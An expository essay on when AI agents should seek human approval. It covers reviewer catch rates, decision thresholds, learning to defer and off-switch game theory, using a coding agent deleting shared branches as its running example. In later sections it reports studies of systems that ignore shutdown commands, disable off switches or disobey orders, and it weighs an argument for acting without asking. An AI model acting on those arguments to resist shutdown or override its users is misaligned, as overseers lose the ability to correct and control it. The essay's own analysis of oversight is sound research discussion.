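Turan stresses that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue curve and isn't a finding about real people. Two-thirds of the 125 actions counted as dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The simulated reviewer also starts with perfect accuracy, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about 83 percent of dangerous commands even early in a session. The simulation makes it plausible that there is a best number of queries, but it can't establish that number.

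Queries also delay one another. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), a system asks only if the expected cost of its own mistake exceeds the cost of the review plus the delay that the new query adds to the queue. If the expert answers one query at a time and no more arrive, the tenth query in the queue adds ten times as much waiting as the first. The system should therefore ask only about more serious doubts as the queue grows. Saketos and colleagues assume that the expert is always right. If a long queue also makes people less accurate, the system has even less reason to add to it.

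### Fewer queries, and better ones

Asking people less often isn't enough to make them catch most dangerous commands. Suppose an agent shows 100 prompts in a session, and one dangerous command is equally likely to appear at any point. If people stop 17 percent of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5 percent in the rest, they catch 11 percent on average. A filter that passed on only a few suspicious prompts might keep the rate at 17 percent, but people would still miss the other 83 percent. Any larger improvement has to come from prompts that people read and can judge.

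Plans may be one such kind of query. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents. This suggests that they read plans more closely, though the 39 percent doesn't measure how often they catch bad plans, because people may also reject a harmless plan when they want something else done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists reviewing plans and flagging irreversible actions among the alternatives to approving every step.

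A plan can replace many prompts. Before deleting 14 shared branches, an agent can list them all, with the date each last changed, and ask once. Approving the list is only useful if the agent keeps to it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) report in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that experienced developers tend to treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. The tool should therefore check each deletion against the approved list and stop any that isn't on it.

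In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers wanted agents to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent wanted to be consulted when instructions were ambiguous. Users probably know what they meant by an ambiguous instruction, but they may not see the danger in a change to critical code unless the prompt describes what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run the script "setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

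The clinicians' response to repeated reminders suggests that an agent should also avoid asking the same thing twice. It could remember earlier answers, but *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit or time pressure rather than a real preference. An agent that treats them as a preference could delete shared branches without asking because its user approved a dozen prompts without reading them.

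## How much is an answer worth if it may be wrong?

Asking for approval is worthwhile only if the answer could change what an AI system does. For a yes-or-no question, this means the system should ask only when its confidence that the action is right falls in a middle range. If it is more confident than that, it should act without asking, because the person's false alarms would do more harm than their catches would prevent. If it is less confident, it should hold back, because even a "yes" would leave too much risk. When a mistake would do far more harm than success would do good, the range moves up toward near-certainty. If the person catches few problems, the range also becomes very narrow.

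### Comparing the three options

Let p be the probability that the user wants the action (in earlier sections, p was a rater's accuracy). The action gains G if the user wants it and loses L if not. The person has a catch rate s and a false alarm rate f, and each query reduces the payoff by c. The system follows the person's answer.

| | User wants the action | User doesn't want it | Expected value |
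|---|---|---|---|
| Act | G | −L | pG − (1−p)L |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask and obey | G with probability 1−f | −L with probability 1−s | p(1−f)G − (1−p)(1−s)L − c |

Asking beats acting when

(1−p)sL > pfG + c

The left side is the loss that the person prevents by stopping unwanted actions. The right side is the gain that false alarms throw away, plus the cost of asking. Asking beats holding back when

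p(1−f)G > (1−p)(1−s)L + c

The left side is the gain from the wanted actions that the person lets through, and the right side is the loss from the unwanted ones they miss, plus the loss from asking itself. The system should ask only if both conditions hold.

If asking takes no time or effort, some values of p satisfy both conditions whenever s is greater than f, meaning the person must be more likely to stop an unwanted action than a wanted one. Someone who refuses 30 percent of requests at random doesn't help, however confident the AI is.

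An answer is worth most when acting and holding back are equally good, which happens when p = L/(G+L). Before subtracting the cost of asking, it is then worth

(s − f) × GL/(G+L)

An infallible person's answer would be worth at most GL/(G+L), and a fallible person's at most s − f times that. If the burden of a query exceeds the fallible person's maximum, the system should never ask.

Doctors face the same choice with imperfect tests. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer divided the probability of disease into three ranges. The doctor rules out the disease without testing if the probability is below a "testing threshold", and starts treatment without testing if it is above a "test-treatment threshold". The test is useful only between these thresholds, which both depend on its accuracy.

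### Deleting the branches

Suppose the coding agent in the shared-branches example can ask someone who is right 75.5 percent of the time, both when the deletion is wanted and when it isn't. The two-rater formula gives this accuracy for 63 percent agreement. Here s is 0.755 and f is 0.245. If a wrong deletion does as much harm as a right one does good, and asking takes no time or effort, the agent should ask only when p is between 24.5 and 75.5 percent. Outside that range, its own best guess is more reliable than the person's answer.

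But a shared branch may contain hours or days of work. Suppose the cleanup saves 15 minutes and a wrong deletion wastes five hours, 20 times as much. If the agent has nobody to ask, it should delete the branches only if it is more than 95.2 percent sure. If it can ask the same person, it should ask when it is between about 86.6 and 98.4 percent sure.

If the agent's confidence is below that range, it should not act even if the person says yes. If it is 80 percent sure and the person approves, it should become 92.5 percent sure, which is still less than the 95.2 percent it needs. It should leave the branches alone or get better information, such as who last changed them.

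Users may be much more reliable than this when asked what they meant. If the user answers correctly 95 percent of the time, the agent should ask whenever it is between 51.3 and 99.7 percent sure. So the same deletion may justify a question about what the user intended but not one about whether a colleague still needs the branch.

The time lost to an interruption narrows the range in which asking is worthwhile. If the interruption takes three minutes, the range for the person who is right 75.5 percent of the time shrinks to between 90.2 and 97.1 percent. At 93 percent, deleting without asking loses seven minutes on average, holding back loses nothing, and asking gains a little over two minutes. Asking this person is never worthwhile if it takes more than about 7.3 minutes.

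The lower end of the range depends mostly on the person's catch rate, because a "yes" is reassuring only from someone who would probably have noticed a problem. The upper end depends more on the false alarm rate. With free queries, raising the catch rate from 75.5 to 90 percent moves the lower end from 86.6 to 72.6 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate from 24.5 to 10 percent lowers it only to 84.5 percent, but raises the upper end from 98.4 to 99.3 percent.

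Making the action reversible can help more than finding a better reviewer. If the agent saves a copy of each branch before deleting it, a wrong deletion might take only 15 minutes to undo. Then L equals G, and an agent that is 93 percent sure should go ahead without asking.

False alarms can also do less harm than the formula assumes. When Claude Code's automated checker wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually only has to retry once, according to Anthropic. A user's mistaken refusal could do as little harm if the agent responds with a safer proposal, such as deleting only the branches the user created.

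### What a typical approval is worth

Most catch rates that researchers have measured are lower than 75.5 percent. The paid testers described in the previous section stopped 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, and Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 3 percent of permission prompts. If s is 13.6 percent and f is 3 percent, a person's approval lowers an action's chance of being harmful from 10 percent to 9 percent. This result is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different groups of people.

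The borrowed 3 percent rate of refusing harmless actions hardly affects this result. Even if the person never refused a harmless action, approval would lower the estimated chance of harm only from 10 to 8.8 percent. A refusal raises it from 10 to about 34 percent, because someone who approves almost everything rarely refuses a harmless action.

The table applies the same calculation to two groups of reviewers from earlier sections, assuming that asking is free.

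| Who answers | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Chance of harm after a "yes" (10% before) | Ask if L = G and p is | Ask if L = 20G and p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater who is right 75.5% of the time | 75.5% | 24.5% | 3.5% | 24.5–75.5% | 86.6–98.4% |
| Experts checking scores for teaching videos | 44% | 10% | 6.5% | 38.4–81.5% | 92.6–98.9% |
| Programmers judging assertions | 49% | 26% | 7.1% | 40.8–65.3% | 93.2–97.4% |
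| Testers' catch rate, users' rejection rate | 13.6% | 3% | 9.0% | 47.1–81.9% | 94.7–98.9% |

When a mistake does 20 times as much harm as a success does good, the system should act only if the chance of harm is below 4.8 percent. If that chance starts at 10 percent, only the first person's approval lowers it enough. Someone with a 3 percent false alarm rate would need a catch rate of at least 56 percent for their approval to do the same.

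With the branch figures, asking the person in the last row is worth at most a minute and a half, which may still justify an approval prompt that takes five seconds to answer. But asking is worthwhile only when the agent is between 94.7 and 98.9 percent sure it is right, so it would need to distinguish a 94 percent chance of being right from a 96 percent chance.

### What a question costs

An agent that has asked a person a question may still find the answer itself while the person is busy. In the model by Wang and colleagues, it should keep searching if the penalty for one more search is smaller than the chance that the search succeeds multiplied by the total penalty for the reply and the remaining wait. In one of their examples, the agent gives up after five failed searches. Their model assumes that the person is never wrong. If the person may be wrong, a successful search also avoids the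 risk of a bad answer, so the agent should be willing to search longer.

*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) accounts for wrong answers when calculating whether a robot should ask a person for help after a failure. The robot can carry out the repair that matches its own diagnosis, or ask one question and then act. The person may answer correctly, vaguely or wrongly. In the worked example, if the robot's diagnosis is 40 percent likely to be right, the expected cost is 7.0 if it acts without asking and 5.4 if it asks first. At 80 percent, the expected costs are 3.0 and 4.8. With these figures, the robot should ask if its diagnosis is less than 59 percent likely to be right.

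That threshold depends heavily on the penalty for asking a question. If the penalty is 1 unit instead of 3, the robot should ask whenever it is less than 82 percent sure. At 6 units, the threshold falls to 24 percent, and at 10 the robot should never ask.

The person's accuracy matters about as much. The published costs imply that the person answers correctly 80 percent of the time, vaguely 15 percent and wrongly 5 percent. If wrong answers rose to 30 percent and correct ones fell to 55 percent, the threshold would fall from 59 to 29 percent.

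These calculations treat the catch rate and the cost of asking as separate numbers, but a reviewer who spends longer usually catches more. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search. If a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find a mistake that is there, the catch rate after V minutes is

s = 1 − e^(−V/5)

One minute of checking catches 18 percent of mistakes, and five minutes catch 63 percent. In Lijo's example, a mistake takes ten minutes to fix if the reviewer finds it and wastes 600 minutes if nobody does. Checking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is above about 0.85 percent.

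In this model, the best amount of checking depends on how often the reviewer expects mistakes. If 10 percent of the work is wrong and the reviewer knows it, they should check each piece for about 12 minutes, which catches 92 percent of the mistakes. A reviewer who believes only 1 percent is wrong should check for about 50 seconds, which catches 15 percent. The last figure is close to the testers' 13.6 percent, but there is no evidence that the testers reasoned this way. They also had no work of their own at risk.

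Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer that compared figures in draft briefs with company filings. When it was told that the drafts contained a tenth as many errors as they did, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when it knew the true error rate. A wrong figure then got through in 22.5 percent of briefs, up from none. People may respond differently, but the experiment suggests a simple improvement to approval prompts. An agent that is only 93 percent sure could say so in the prompt, so the user knows to spend more time on it than on the last 50.

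### Asking several people

Combining several unreliable answers can produce a more reliable one. If three people are each right 75.5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 85 percent of the time. With five people, it is right 90 percent of the time.

Majority voting helps much less when the same questions are hard for everyone. In the earlier example, people are right 95 percent of the time on half the questions and guess between two answers at random on the other half. One person is right 72.5 percent of the time, and the majority of three about 74.6 percent. Even a huge panel can't do better than 75 percent, because voting doesn't help when everyone is guessing. A designer who knew only the 72.5 percent average and assumed independent errors would expect the majority of three to be right 81 percent of the time.

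The way the votes divide still helps show how reliable the answer is. In this example, the three people are unanimous on 55 percent of questions and right on 89 percent of those. When they split two to one, the majority is right only 57 percent of the time. An agent that gets a split vote should therefore treat the question as unresolved.

If most people would give the same wrong answer, a majority vote is less likely to be right than one person's answer. On a question that only one person in ten gets right, a majority vote among three people is right less than 3 percent of the time.

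The best voting rule also depends on the stakes. The next table compares three rules when voters are each right 75.5 percent of the time and err independently. It again assumes that asking carries no penalty and that a mistake loses 20 times as much as a success gains.

| Rule | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Ask if p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 75.5% | 24.5% | 86.6–98.4% |
| Majority of three decides | 84.9% | 15.1% | 78.0–99.1% |
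| All three must approve | 98.5% | 57.0% | 40.6–97.2% |

Requiring all three people to approve blocks more than half of the wanted actions, but it makes approval much stronger evidence. If the agent is 75 percent sure that the user wants the branches gone, it should not delete them on a two-to-one vote in favor, but it should if all three approve. If the agent is already 90 percent sure, majority voting does better on average because it blocks fewer wanted deletions. Under the unanimous rule, the agent can save time by asking people one after another and stopping at the first refusal.

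Majority voting works particularly badly when the voters seldom notice danger. If three people each catch 13.6 percent of dangerous commands independently, a majority will object to only 5 percent of them. Letting any one of the three stop a command still catches only 36 percent, and it raises the false alarm rate from 3 percent for one person to 9 percent for the group.

### Deciding case by case who should answer

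People are better at some cases than others, which average error rates don't show. Learning to defer is a method for training a system to choose, for each case, between its own answer and an expert's. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two components together: a classifier, which answers, and a "rejector", which decides whether to pass the case to the expert. They prove that when all errors are equally bad and asking carries no penalty, the system should defer if the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right on that case. If asking does carry a penalty, the expert's advantage has to be at least as large as the penalty.

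An expert who is less accurate than a model overall can still improve the results. Suppose the model is right on 95 percent of routine cases and 65 percent of unusual ones, while the expert is right on 70 and 80 percent, respectively. If the two kinds of case are equally common, the model averages 80 percent and the expert 75. Sending only the unusual cases to the expert raises the average to 87.5 percent.

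Training a classifier together with the rule for deferring to an expert lets the classifier specialize. In an example from Mozannar and Sontag, the data contain two groups, and the expert is perfect on the larger one. A simple classifier trained on all the data fits neither group well. If the larger group is left to the expert, the classifier can be fitted to the smaller one, where the expert needs help.

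*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) shows that this advantage shrinks as the classifier becomes more flexible, because a flexible model has less need to neglect some cases to do well on others. Such a model may still benefit from deferring, but its developers can train it first and then work out when it should defer.

Either way, the system needs examples of that person's answers paired with the correct answers. Charusaie and colleagues give the example of installing a system that reads chest X-rays in a new hospital, where it has to learn the strengths and weaknesses of radiologists it has never worked with. Their method reduces the radiologists' work by choosing which cases they label, instead of having them label every case.

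A coding agent rarely has a record of how often its user catches dangerous commands. To estimate that rate to within ten percentage points, it would need to see how the user responded to about 100 dangerous commands. If one command in 50 is dangerous, that takes about 5,000 prompts, and by then the user may be paying less attention. Planted errors would provide the data sooner, as long as they resemble the real dangers.

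The person's accuracy also depends on what the system shows them. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system chooses both an expert and what information to give them. An expert who would be the second choice without help may become the best choice after seeing the right document. In the branch example, a colleague who doesn't recognize a branch by name may immediately know whether it matters when shown who last changed it.

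### Using the answer as evidence

A system that always adopts the expert's answer ignores the information it already had. Pugnana and colleagues instead propose "learning to ask", a method that feeds the answer into a second model, which combines it with the original data. The answer can be a verdict, a statement of how sure the expert is, a test result or a written report. Learning to defer is the special case in which the second model always repeats the expert's verdict.

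Pugnana and colleagues also prove that a system that can query the expert on only a fixed share of cases should choose those where the answer is expected to reduce its errors most. These aren't necessarily the cases it is least sure about, because the expert might also be guessing on those, and the query could have helped on another case.

When a single yes-or-no question to one person is worth asking, a system that weighs the answer does the same thing as one that obeys it. Both act on a "yes" and hold back on a "no". They differ only when the question is not worth asking. Suppose a system is 95 percent sure that the user wants an action, gains and losses are equal, and a person who is right 75.5 percent of the time objects. The chance that the user wants the action is still 86 percent. A system that weighs the answer would act anyway, so it had no reason to ask.

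A system that overrules refusals raises a different problem. The off-switch game, a simple model of a machine that a person can turn off, was designed to study that problem.

Treating the answer as evidence helps more when the system can combine several answers or when a reply contains more than a yes or no. Suppose an agent asks whether it can delete some old branches. If the person has a high false alarm rate, a bare "no" may hardly change the agent's estimate. A reply such as "No, Priya still needs the payments branch" can settle the question, because the agent can check the reason against the branch's history and can still delete the other branches.

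*Value of Information* (2026) turns the same reasoning into a procedure for agents built on language models. The agent writes a few possible questions and estimates the probabilities of the likely replies to each. It works out what it would believe and do after each reply, and how good the result would be on average. The question's score is that average minus both the value of acting on current beliefs and a penalty for asking. If the best question has a positive score, the agent asks it, updates its beliefs and repeats the process, up to a set number of questions. Otherwise, it takes the action that looks best.

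The scores are only as accurate as the agent's estimate of how reliable the replies are. Suppose gains and losses are equal and the agent is undecided. A reply that is always right would be worth half of G, but a reply from someone who is right 75.5 percent of the time would be worth about a quarter of G. An agent that treats every reply as true will therefore value the question at about twice its worth and interrupt people too often.

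### Reviewers and a fixed reliability target

Organizations may decide how reliable the combined work of people and AI must be, and then ask how much human review that requires. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Scale AI, tested 16 AI systems this way on 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the system searches a patient's record to determine whether they developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It gives a verdict and states how confident it is. Verdicts below a confidence threshold go to a human reviewer.

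If the system keeps a share k of the cases and is right on a fraction a of those, and reviewers are right on a fraction h of the rest, then overall reliability is

R = ka + (1−k)h

Chatrath and colleagues looked for the threshold that met each reliability target with the least review. Their main analysis assumes that reviewers are 90 percent accurate, which they didn't measure, and they repeated the analysis with other values.

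| Assumed reviewer accuracy | Mean share of cases sent to review | Highest target met without reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| 85% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 53.0% | At least 85% |
| 95% | 44.6% | At least 85% |
| 100% | 38.9% | At least 85% |

Lowering the reviewers' assumed accuracy from 90 to 80 percent adds 23 percentage points to the average review load. Less accurate reviewers improve expected accuracy less per case, so the system has to send them more cases to reach the same target. For example, the published figures for Claude Sonnet 5 at a target of 76 percent imply that it was right on about 55 percent of the cases it sent to review. A reviewer who is right 90 percent of the time raises expected accuracy on those cases by 35 percentage points, compared with 25 points for one who is right 80 percent of the time.

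The averages exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the targets run up to 85 percent and some cannot be reached with weaker reviewers. But the pattern also appears at a single attainable target, 76 percent. To reach it, nine of the 16 systems would have to send every case to reviewers if those reviewers were right 80 percent of the time, but only one would have to if they were right 90 percent of the time.

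This differs from the earlier rule, under which a less accurate person is worth asking less often, because a fixed target has to be met however much asking that takes, while the earlier rule lets a system stop asking when the answers aren't worth it. Sending everything to review can even reduce accuracy. Claude Opus 5 was right 83 percent of the time on the half of cases it was most confident about, so reviewers who are right 80 percent of the time would make those verdicts slightly worse.

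Chatrath and colleagues also calculated how accurate reviewers would have to be for each system to meet the 76 percent target at its chosen threshold. The required accuracy ranged from 66 percent for GPT-5.5 to 89 percent for GPT-5.6 Luna, and one system would miss the target even with perfect reviewers. Reviewers may find even the lower figures hard to reach, because they see the cases that the system was unsure about. Chatrath and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers' accuracy may depend on which cases reach them, but their calculations treat it as constant.

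The amount of review needed also depends on how well a system's stated confidence separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8 and 72.5 percent. Reaching the 76 percent target required review of 39.2 percent of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6 percent of Sonnet 5's, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence made this separation better.

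Some systems' stated confidence was too crude for decisions of this kind. Google's Gemini models reported 100 percent confidence on up to 73 percent of cases, although they were right only about 71 percent of the time overall. Such overconfidence does a lot of harm when mistakes are serious. If an agent believes it is 99 percent sure about the shared branches but is right only 90 percent of the time, it will delete them without asking and lose about 16 minutes on average. Asking the person who is right 75.5 percent of the time would gain nearly three minutes, not counting the interruption.

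## If the AI system is more accurate than the person, should it still ask?

An AI system that makes fewer mistakes than a person should still ask that person if a wrong action would do far more harm than blocking a correct one, or if the decision belongs to the person. A person who makes more mistakes overall may still stop enough of the system's worst ones to make asking worthwhile. The system can often act alone on routine, reversible steps.

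### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a machine has a reason to let a person turn it off. In their model, a robot is considering an action with value U to a human, but it doesn't know U exactly. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims only to maximize value for the human. The coding agent in the branches example has the same three options.

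If the human always permits good actions and stops bad ones, and waiting for the human's decision takes no time or effort, then waiting is never worse than acting immediately. If the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad, waiting is strictly better, even if the robot is very confident that the action is good, because the human will stop the action if it is bad.

Real people make mistakes, so let π(U) be the probability that the human permits an action of value U. Suppose the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is then

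Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

In this formula, σ² measures how uncertain the robot is. The slope π′ is how quickly the chance of permission rises as the action gets better, and E[π′] is the average of that slope over the values the robot considers possible. The slope is zero for someone who approves everything or answers at random. The size of μ is how strongly the robot's estimate favors acting or holding back, and Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules that estimate. The first term is therefore the gain from overruling that comes from the human knowing something about U, and the second is the loss if overruling happened at random.

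For example, let μ and σ both be 1, so the robot thinks the action is 84 percent likely to be good. The human judges the action's value with a normally distributed error and permits the action if the judged value is positive. The noise in the table is the standard deviation of that error.

| Noise | Gain from the human's knowledge | Loss from overruling | Δ | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
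| 0 | 0.24 | 0.16 | +0.08 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.19 | +0.05 | 78% | 7% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.24 | −0.02 | 68% | 16% |

At a noise of 1, the robot should act without waiting. The human would be right about 82 percent of the time, slightly less often than the robot.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler could hardly judge whether the car was driving badly, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

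The noisy human in the model errs mostly when little is at stake, because an action that is much better or worse than doing nothing is easy to judge. The testers in Anthropic's study, however, approved 86 percent of the clearly dangerous commands. When people approve prompts without reading them, their approval barely depends on whether the action is good or bad, even when the stakes are high, so the robot has little reason to wait for it.

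Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumptions about normal distributions. They show that the robot's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. Their value for waiting matches the "ask and obey" value in the previous section, before subtracting the cost of asking. (Their published rule for choosing between acting and waiting contains a slip that would make acting alone never preferable, but the expected values in their proof are right.)

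### The argument for acting alone

The error rates in earlier sections suggest a simple argument that the system should act without asking. Whoever makes fewer mistakes should decide, and the system has information showing that it makes fewer than the person.

People make more mistakes than AI systems on some tasks. Models already match or exceed experts on well-defined physics calculations, and Anthropic's classifier blocked far more of the planted dangerous commands than people did. But the comparison of accuracy has to cover the questions the system would ask a person, such as which branches the user meant.

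Asking can still be better than deciding alone, even if the person is less accurate than the system on exactly those cases. Suppose the coding agent is 97 percent sure that a deletion is wanted, and it can ask someone who is right 75.5 percent of the time. As before, a wanted deletion saves 15 minutes and an unwanted one wastes five hours. Acting alone gains 5.6 minutes on average, and asking gains 8.8 minutes, not counting the interruption. The person often blocks wanted deletions, but stopping one unwanted deletion saves as much time as blocking 20 wanted ones loses.

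If the agent is 99.5 percent sure, acting alone is better. Asking the same person would lose about two and a half minutes per deletion, even if the question took no time. For an action that is easy to undo, the agent could act alone at much lower confidence.

The argument also rests on a confusion between disobeying a person and not asking them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), a human gives a robot an order at every step, and the robot decides whether to follow it. If the human sometimes gives bad orders, a robot that correctly infers what the human wants does better on average than one that always obeys. But this robot learns what the human wants from the orders, so the result supports using orders as evidence, not doing without them.

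In the simulations, the robot followed fewer orders as it learned, until it followed only the best ones. When the human was less rational, the robot could eventually improve more on the orders, but it took longer to learn because the orders were less informative.

### When the system misjudges what people want

A robot can improve on the human's orders only if its model of the human is good enough. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model leaves out something the human cares about disobeys too often, and can do worse than one that always obeys. For example, if a coding agent's model of what its user cares about includes tidiness and disk space but not colleagues' unfinished work, the instruction "leave those branches alone" would look like a mistake. Adding irrelevant considerations to the robot's model did less damage. The robot became more obedient but still did better than one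 that always obeys.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for whether the robot's model is missing considerations. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one on its own. If it often can't, the model is probably incomplete and the robot should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

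Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a system ignores human orders because its model of human values contains an error. A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In a tenth of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the system calculates the risky action's value as 2 or 54. Both values exceed 1, so the system takes the risky action whatever the human says, even though it assumes that the human gives the best order more than 99 percent of the time.

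The faulty system loses 50 in 5 percent of all cases, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other cases can't make up for this, since none is worth more than 2. Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help if the system decides whether to follow it, because the system always miscalculates that continuing is better. If the programmers instead hard-code the system to stop on command, the human can order the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys. The average result is then +0.9. Hard-coding still fails if the system can avoid the situations in which the shutdown command works.

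Carey also describes an error that Milli and colleagues' test would miss. If the system can't distinguish a better action from a worse one, it may appear to predict the human's orders perfectly and then carry out the worse action every time.

These examples are the best reason to doubt that the system knows it is more accurate. If its confidence comes from the same model that may be wrong, high confidence doesn't rule out an error. Similarly, in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a robot that learns a human's tastes from a set of choices, such as which of two risotto recipes the human prefers. They prove that if the human is fallible and the robot's estimate includes no uncertainty, the robot should never defer by its own calculation, even if its estimate is wrong. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only its single best estimate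 never deferred, while robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

A small chance that the agent's model of the user is faulty can change whether it should ask before deleting the branches. If the agent is 99.5 percent confident that the deletion is wanted, it should delete them without asking. But suppose there is a 3 percent chance that its model is faulty, in which case it would be right only half the time. The deletion is then only 98 percent likely to be wanted, and asking the person who is right 75.5 percent of the time becomes worthwhile if the interruption is short.

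But a system's doubt about its own accuracy doesn't justify asking about everything. Designers can measure its accuracy on cases with known answers, without relying on its own confidence. If it has done better than people on many similar cases, there is much less reason for doubt. There is more reason for doubt in unfamiliar cases and on questions about what people want, where known answers are harder to get. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also show that making a robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants reduces its value to the human, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

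Even a suitably uncertain system may not defer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that the system may not value learning, or may not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a system may have a reason to disable its off switch even if the human is perfectly rational, because it may have information the human lacks. *Human Control* (2023) proves that one kind of value-learning system will obey shutdown requests, but only under several conditions. One is that the human never requests shutdown when it isn't needed, which means a false alarm rate of zero.

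*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether ignoring a fallible person's shutdown command is a feature or a bug. Ignoring the command is right in the toddler's car but not in Carey's example, even though the system would calculate in both cases that the person is mistaken. This is a good reason to have the system stop on command regardless of that calculation, at least when a responsible adult gives the command. Such a rule doesn't require the system to ask more often. For example, an agent can delete temporary files without approval and still stop as soon as the user tells it to.

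### Average accuracy and rare disasters

A system that is right almost every time can still be likely to cause a disaster eventually. If an agent takes 10,000 actions, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying something irreplaceable, it has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once.

Whether asking helps depends on how often the person catches disastrous actions. If someone reviews every action and stops 75.5 percent of the disastrous ones, the chance of at least one disaster falls to 22 percent. If they stop 13.6 percent, as the testers did, it falls only to 58 percent. The risk of rare disasters is a good reason not to rely on the system's average accuracy, but it is a reason to ask a person only if that person can recognize the danger.

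A person's average accuracy is just as poor a guide to how many disasters they would stop. Designers have to compare people and the system on the same kind of danger, because Anthropic's classifier did far worse in Ji and colleagues' test of unclear tasks than in Anthropic's own test.

### The right to decide

A person's error rate can indicate how much harm their decisions may do, but some decisions are theirs to make even if a system would make them better. A user may want to keep a private code branch for a bad reason. Correctly predicting that they will never open it again doesn't give an agent the right to delete it. Similarly, a competent adult can usually refuse medical treatment even if the doctor is more likely to be right about the outcome.

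This right doesn't mean that the system has to ask every time. For example, the user can tell the agent to delete any branch already merged into the project. The agent then respects the user's authority when it deletes those branches without asking, as long as it stays within what the user authorized.

The right is also limited to decisions that are the person's to make. For example, it doesn't extend to a colleague's work, and a toddler has no authority over how a car drives.

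In the example where the agent is 99.5 percent sure, it loses two and a half minutes per deletion by obeying someone who mistakenly blocks a quarter of the wanted deletions. That loss may be acceptable if it lets people control their own work, but the same error rate could be fatal in an emergency.

Mistaken refusals usually do less harm than mistaken orders, because the agent can propose a deletion again but may not be able to undo one. An agent can accept a refusal without argument but question an order that looks like a slip, for example by noting that one of the branches to be deleted changed yesterday. A mistaken refusal can do as much harm as a mistaken order when doing nothing is dangerous, as when someone tells a self-driving car not to brake.

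Accepting every correction is harder to defend on factual questions, where nobody's rights are at stake. *MyMentorLLM* (2026) had language models play trainee therapists who diagnosed simulated patients and then received feedback from a simulated mentor. The feedback raised accuracy on borderline personality disorder from 65 to 83 percent, but lowered it on major depression from 91 to 83 percent. Most of the larger models abandoned almost none of their correct diagnoses after the feedback, but the smallest model abandoned 12 to 16 percent. It gave up correct answers too easily, and asking more often would not have fixed that.

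### Learning from a mentor

Some researchers have designed agents that ask for help, and can prove how well these agents perform. The person asked, called a mentor, chooses an action for the agent instead of approving one it has proposed. This difference matters when applying measured error rates, because a programmer who clicks "yes" on a dangerous command without reading it might never have typed that command. Cohen and Hutter (2020) similarly warn in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a mentor may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take those actions.

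Their agent considers many possible models of the world and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a set level, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the plan whose worst result across those models is best. It tends to let the mentor choose instead when the mentor seems likely to do much better than that worst result, and it always does so if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

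Cohen and Hutter prove that this agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking falls toward zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to be the first to cause any event from a broad class, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. The mentor may still cause the event, so the guarantee prevents a catastrophe only if the mentor can be trusted not to cause it. The guarantee also requires the true model of the world to be among those the agent considers, and the agent would need an impractical amount of computation.

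The mentor doesn't have to be good at everything. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1 and choosing tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, so it outperforms the mentor.

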